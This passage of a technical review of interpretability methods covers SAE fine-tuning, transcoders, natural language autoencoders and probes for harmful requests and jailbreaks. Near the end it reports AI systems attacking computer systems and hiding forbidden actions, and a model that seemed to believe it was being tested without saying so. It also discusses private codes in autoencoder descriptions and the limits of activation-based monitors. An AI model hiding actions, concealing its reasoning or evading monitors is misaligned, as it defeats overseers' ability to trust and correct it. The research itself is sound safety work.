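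Splicing an SAE's reconstruction into the model raises the model's loss, and this stage reduced that increase by 20 to 50 per cent. For SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat using the mixed loss throughout training when L0 was 40, 80 or 160, but did worse when L0 was 20.

Other small corrections achieved similar gains. Karvonen tried adding a small trainable layer after the SAE, adapting the language model, and changing the SAE's weights by a matrix of rank 2. The rank-2 change alone gave more than half of the improvement, and combining methods added very little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that any of these methods can correct. If so, much of the advantage of end-to-end training may come from correcting this error rather than from finding better features.

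SAEBench scores partly support this reading. Fine-tuning improved sparse probing and causal editing for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but its effects on TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. SAEs trained with the mixed loss from the start did notably worse than ordinary ones on causal editing and absorption, even though splicing them in raised the model's loss by a similar amount. Karvonen suspects that the training data may be partly responsible, because end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order and can't shuffle the activations. Karvonen also suggests that these SAEs may be closer to the model's own computation and that the benchmarks may favour tidier latents, but the scores can't show which explanation is right.

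### Matching the computation of a layer

Transcoders, which stood in for the MLP in the study of interference weights, have the form of an SAE but a different target, the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in 2024 to make computations easier to trace. An SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so one latent's effect on another differs from input to input. A transcoder replaces the neurons with latents that read from and write to the residual stream directly, and the connection between two latents is a fixed weight.

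The new target also removes some distinctions that the model doesn't use. If an MLP reads only the sum of "red" and "circle", an SAE on its input should have a latent for each, whereas a transcoder needs only latents that read the sum. But this applies to one MLP at a time. A transcoder still has to predict everything the MLP writes, even parts that no later layer reads, and squared error still determines which parts of the output matter most.

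Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to all layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latent strengths at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The team at Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Letting latents write to several layers makes the resulting circuits much shorter, because a latent that persists through the model doesn't have to appear again at every layer.

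When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced every MLP, the most likely next token matched the original model's on just 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, since the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

### Error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model so that its activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant called an error node. They also hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

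The effects on each latent then add up linearly, so the researchers can draw a graph of which latents, input tokens and error nodes contributed to the prediction. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for writing each word's first letter. Together, these latents promote "DAG".

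The error nodes guarantee an exact match for any transcoder, even a bad one, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. An error node connects to later latents but has no connections from earlier ones, so the graph shows what the error affected but not what caused it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that these nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the influence on the output, especially on complex or unusual prompts. In earlier work on circuits of SAE latents, Karvonen notes, the error was also often among the most important contributors.

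The graphs leave out more than the error nodes. They typically contain far too many connections to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and cuts the explained behaviour by 20 per cent. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. For example, "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly directed attention.

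Interventions are a better test than the exact match. Ameisen and colleagues changed the original model's activations along a latent's direction and checked whether other latents and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

A cross-layer transcoder's sparsity penalty can favour skipping steps that the original model performs. Suppose one MLP turns "Lyon" into "France" and a later one turns "France" into "Paris". The transcoder can represent this with two latents, one per step, or with a single latent that reads "Lyon", writes "France" to the first MLP's output and writes "Paris" to the second's. Both versions predict the outputs perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the single latent because fewer latents are active. The graph then shows a direct connection from "Lyon" to "Paris". Changing "France" to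 "Italy" between the two layers would change the original model's answer, but not this transcoder's.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the effect in a small model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes yield sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. A cross-layer transcoder's latents can write to later layers, which makes its circuits short but also lets it skip steps. An ordinary transcoder can't skip steps this way because its latents write only to their own layer.

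### Changing the model

Fine-tuning can also leave the SAE as it is and adjust the language model. Chen and colleagues, whose method greatly reduced the loss with several SAEs in place, add a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix they adapt:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Only $A$ and $B$ are trained, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how much the model can change. In tests with a single SAE, training used only 15 million tokens and had not fully converged. Higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss. The gains were largest for small dictionaries, low L0s and large models, possibly because splicing in the SAE had raised the loss more in those cases before training.

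Adapters placed before the SAE change the activations that its latents describe, and with some kinds of SAE they can also lower the loss just by making more latents active. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted only the layers after the SAE in these single-SAE tests. The latents still describe the original activations, but the later layers have changed, so a low loss shows only that *some* network similar to the original can predict well from the reconstruction.

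A more drastic option is to train the model to be easy to decompose in the first place. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues trained a model's own weights along with a sparse codebook, which resembles an SAE's dictionary. According to Braun and colleagues, they had to do so to get adequate performance. Miller and colleagues (2026) train a model jointly with a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions. If the directions $d_i$ are exactly perpendicular and have length one, then

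$$d_j \cdot \sum_i z_i d_i = z_j$$

so reading one latent's strength takes a single weighted sum, with no interference from the others. The drawback is that exactly perpendicular directions leave no room for superposition, and nearly perpendicular ones bring back some interference.

In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers with sparse weights. If most weights are zero, each unit has few connections to explain, so the number of virtual weights should be much more manageable. Barez and colleagues classify weight-sparse training, along with training for sparse features, as interpretability by design.

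A much narrower intervention gives some idea of how much such objectives raise a model's loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) continued training Pythia-160M with an added objective to keep chosen words readable from its activations by a linear classifier. With 64 words, a newly trained classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting whether a word was present, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. The model's loss rose by only 0.01 nats, which is within the noise. With 512 words and a larger weight on the added objective, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, about as much as splicing a small SAE into the same model.

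None of these retrained models explains the original one. Two networks can make the same predictions by different computations, and the extra training objective makes the new network more likely to compute differently. This doesn't matter if developers are willing to deploy the new model, because people can then interpret the model they use. But if the goal is to understand an existing model, a retrained copy can at most suggest hypotheses to test on the original.

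### Replacing the code with text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) drops both the sparse code and the linear dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes up to about 500 tokens of description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. With $h$ for the activation, rescaled to length one, $z$ for the text and $R$ for the reconstructor, the loss is

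$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Both models start as copies of the one under study. They first train on summaries of text snippets in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking at the end of each snippet. The reconstructor then trains by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting style. Reconstructions from the descriptions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after the first stage and 60 to 80 per cent at the end.

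Because the code is free text, it doesn't require each feature to have a fixed direction. In principle it could describe circles, dense features and information stored in nonlinear ways. But the verbaliser is as opaque as the model it describes. Anyone can inspect an SAE latent's encoder direction, but no one can tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a given sentence.

### Do the descriptions grow more informative?

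Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions from three Claude models on questions with known answers. Scores improved during training on every test, but some gains were modest. On classification questions about the text, for example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The descriptions also have some causal connection to the model's behavior. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Opus 4.6 seemed to plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse equivalents, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

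In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B either an essay or descriptions of its own activations on that essay, and asked for the writer's native language. They did the same for the age of blog authors and the period of old books. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions.

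Longer training didn't always help. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose steeply in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, as did recovery of a secret word that the model was trained to hide, but the scores for book periods and for methods of solving maths problems fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training drops information that is useful to a reader but contributes little to the reconstruction.

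### Claims that the activation may not contain

Many statements in the descriptions are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions into single claims and compared each with the source text. For all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims. In one of their own NLAs, a description of a text about a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell gave him three other names.

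Studies differ on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in the Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more informative, so training can make them more useful but less accurate.

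*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the reconstruction objective does not require an NLA's claims to be plausible. The paper compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's honest guesses about each text, the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the first one's claims were plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

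Part of the explanation is that a few correct details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, still explained 67 per cent of the variance. False claims can also help if the verbaliser uses them consistently. If it always writes "Portuguese fishing villages" for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for.

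In a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto found that changing a specific claim to a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information known to be there. In small synthetic settings, all five ordinary training runs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information in those descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

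Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. SAEs have the same weakness, since many dictionaries can rebuild an activation. But an SAE latent comes without a description, so nobody mistakes it for a statement about the model until someone has interpreted it, whereas an NLA produces fluent statements from the start.

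The error rates need careful interpretation because they are based on comparing claims with the text, not with the activation. A model might represent the wrong king of a dynasty, and a description that names him would then be accurate but would still be counted as an error. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on broad themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since both are more often true. They also recommend confirming important findings by other methods.

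### Rewarding more than reconstruction

Two groups have tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps that used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts the researchers had injected. Applying the reward throughout training instead made the descriptions vague. The judge can only assess claims that can be checked against the text, so the reward does not directly make claims about the model's thinking more reliable.

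Lek and colleagues identified a gap in the reconstruction reward itself. Suppose a description is compatible with several activations of length one, whose average is $\mu$. The best single guess, also of length one, has an expected squared error of

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

A description reduces the error only if it changes the average of the activations that remain possible. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the description gets no credit.

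Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. A description that narrows the activation's direction to east or west now helps, because the noisy copy indicates which. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, while false claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues note that it can reward unsupported wording that helps predict the activation.

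The table compares the alternatives.

| Method | What it changes | Main result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Matches predictions instead of activations | About half the active latents or fewer at a similar splice cost | Can use routes the model doesn't take |
| KL fine-tuning | Adds predictions to the loss at the end | Splice cost 20–50% lower | Mixed results on other measures |
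| Cross-layer transcoder | Predicts MLP outputs from earlier activations | Same next token on 50% of test prompts | Error nodes and skipped steps |
| Adapters around an SAE | Adjusts the language model | Much lower loss with several SAEs | Describes or relies on altered layers |
| Training for sparsity | Builds a new model | Fewer connections to explain | Doesn't explain the original model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Uses text instead of latents | 60–80% of variance explained | Many specific claims are false |

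## What success and failure on practical tasks show

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check latents against, so several groups tested latents on practical tasks in 2025. If latents match the variables that a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should depend on what the model represents about a text, not on incidental wording in the training examples, and so should keep working on unfamiliar text. Strengthening a latent should also make the model express the corresponding concept. Three studies tested these predictions, and simpler methods beat SAEs in all of them.

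### Detecting harmful requests

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports the first of these studies. The team built detectors for harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. To test the detectors on unfamiliar data, the team used another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

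The baseline was a linear probe on the residual stream. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar data but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

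To check how much relevant information the SAE preserves, they also trained a linear probe on its whole reconstruction. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary one on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE had evidently lost information that mattered little on familiar data but was important for generalising.

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations and suspect that more than one applies. The SAE may lack some relevant features or represent them badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's features. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the relevant ones. Either of the last two problems could occur even with a perfect SAE.

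### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered far more tasks: 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples.

With so many tasks, some SAE probes will win by luck. The researchers therefore picked, for each task, whichever of five standard kinds of classifier did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added. The second time, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

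SAE probes seemed most likely to help where ordinary probes are hard to train. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often generalised worse than logistic regression.

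One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the altered data by 0.024. The dictionary had a good latent for this task, so part of the failure came from how the probe selected latents.

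In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results kept disappearing when they improved the baselines. Most of their probes used only the last token. When they let SAE probes use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, the share of tasks on which these probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also use every token. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better but were not significantly better for probing, which fits the SAEBench results.

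### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from descriptions of latents in Google DeepMind's published SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. For steering, the Gemma model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer. An AI judge gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall.

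| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

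Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from bad descriptions. Using labelled texts to choose a latent closed about 90% of the gap to the linear probe without changing the dictionary. But word counts, which don't involve the model, did about as well, so a high detection score here is weak evidence about what the model represents.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse than SAEs at steering. A direction can thus show that a concept is present even if later layers don't respond to it in the expected way. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering.

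### Better results from selected latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a latent a tag if it fired often on posts with that tag and seldom on others. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that scored low on a measure meant to predict steering ability, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

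On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, and matched it for several forums. Prompting was still better, but it had also improved, possibly because the tags were simpler than the original descriptions, which may also explain part of the SAEs' gain. However, when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept, SAEs had nearly caught up with prompting.

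Leaving out the measure of steering ability lowered the scores only modestly. Most of the selected latents were therefore chosen by what they respond to, and they still changed the output as expected. This is fairly good evidence that some latents represent concepts the model can also use in writing, but it doesn't show that typical latents do. The method keeps only the best matches, whereas AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list. A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, which suggests another way to choose latents.

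### How a correct dictionary can lose

A linear probe has labels, which show it the combination of features that a task needs. Suppose that 100 of a model's features contribute equally to what people call harmful intent. Their directions are perpendicular, and their strengths $a_i$ are independent with equal variance. A probe along the sum of these directions reads the total exactly:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{100} f_i\Big)\cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i$$

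A probe on 20 latents from a perfect dictionary adds up only 20 of the 100 strengths, so its correlation with the total is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. It does much worse than the best direction, even though every latent is a real feature and the model may never use that direction.

A wrong dictionary can also outperform the correct one on a practical task. In the example with coloured shapes, the merged latent "red triangle" detects red triangles perfectly. Neither matching latent in the correct dictionary does, because "red" also fires on red circles and "triangle" also fires on blue triangles. Success can even come from having many latents to choose from, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with frozen baselines for single-latent probing.

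The interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a related objection in the discussion of the DeepMind results. Marks would not have been surprised if sparse probes generalised no better than ordinary ones, even with an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap between the probes counts against SAEs on practical grounds. That is a convincing argument about usefulness, but it doesn't answer Marks's point that an SAE could find real features and still do badly on this test.

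Another commenter suggested that the model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the human labels define it. An SAE could find the model's representation and still score worse than a probe that learned the human definition. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would better test whether latents are real features in the causal sense, because the labels would come from what the model does.

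### Finding concepts that nobody had listed

Peng and colleagues' position paper argues that the negative results all concern known concepts. In detection, steering and unlearning, someone names a concept in advance and the method has to act on it. The researchers think it unsurprising that SAEs do worse than other methods on these tasks, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and chat models are trained extensively to follow prompts. They argue that SAEs are more promising for finding concepts that nobody has named in advance. A linear probe may predict which headlines people will click on, but it doesn't supply a list of possible reasons. An SAE trained on headlines supplies such a list, because it has latents for topics and styles such as protests, economic inequality and "how to" instructions. Researchers can then test which of these are associated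 with more clicks.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found such an unlisted concept in their own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. They found that every harmful example was an instruction, while the harmless dataset included questions. They then removed this and other formatting differences. They are unsure whether they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The linear probe could have learned the same shortcut, so the correction probably helped it too, which means the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

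Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a widely used grammar dataset, one latent picked out ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". In a dataset of human and AI writing, latents showed that the AI texts ended more often with a full stop. But they later found the same flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The SAE was considerably easier to use, and they suspect that the probe would miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important.

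These discoveries are good evidence that latents track recognisable patterns in text, but weaker evidence about the model's own variables. The question-mark latent would have exposed the flaw whether or not the model uses punctuation to detect harm. Smith and colleagues even suggest using an SAE for one model to clean data intended for another. Testing a hypothesis about the model itself still requires an intervention.

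Marks sees more value in cases where people know which concept is causing trouble but have no labelled data that isolates it. One example is a profession classifier that also relies on gender, as in SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal. If every example of one profession is male and every example of another is female, a probe trained on those labels can't separate profession from gender. A person can still read the latents' descriptions and switch off those for gender. This worked in a study that Marks co-authored, although deleting gendered words later worked too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thinks that few other methods could handle a harder version.

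### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority when it published its negative results. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment alone would not have justified this. They also cite other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning, known defects such as absorption, and the scarcity of clear successes outside rather contrived settings. They doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability and find it unclear whether models have a single true set of concepts. But they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexpected behaviour, and recommended that further research study the method's limitations instead of pursuing small gains in sparsity and reconstruction.

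In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader shift over the previous year away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress empirically. Under this policy, an approximate method is acceptable if it helps with the problem.

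Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less about what they are doing. A third is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

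Anthropic has found it easier to translate activations into text than to explain every mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
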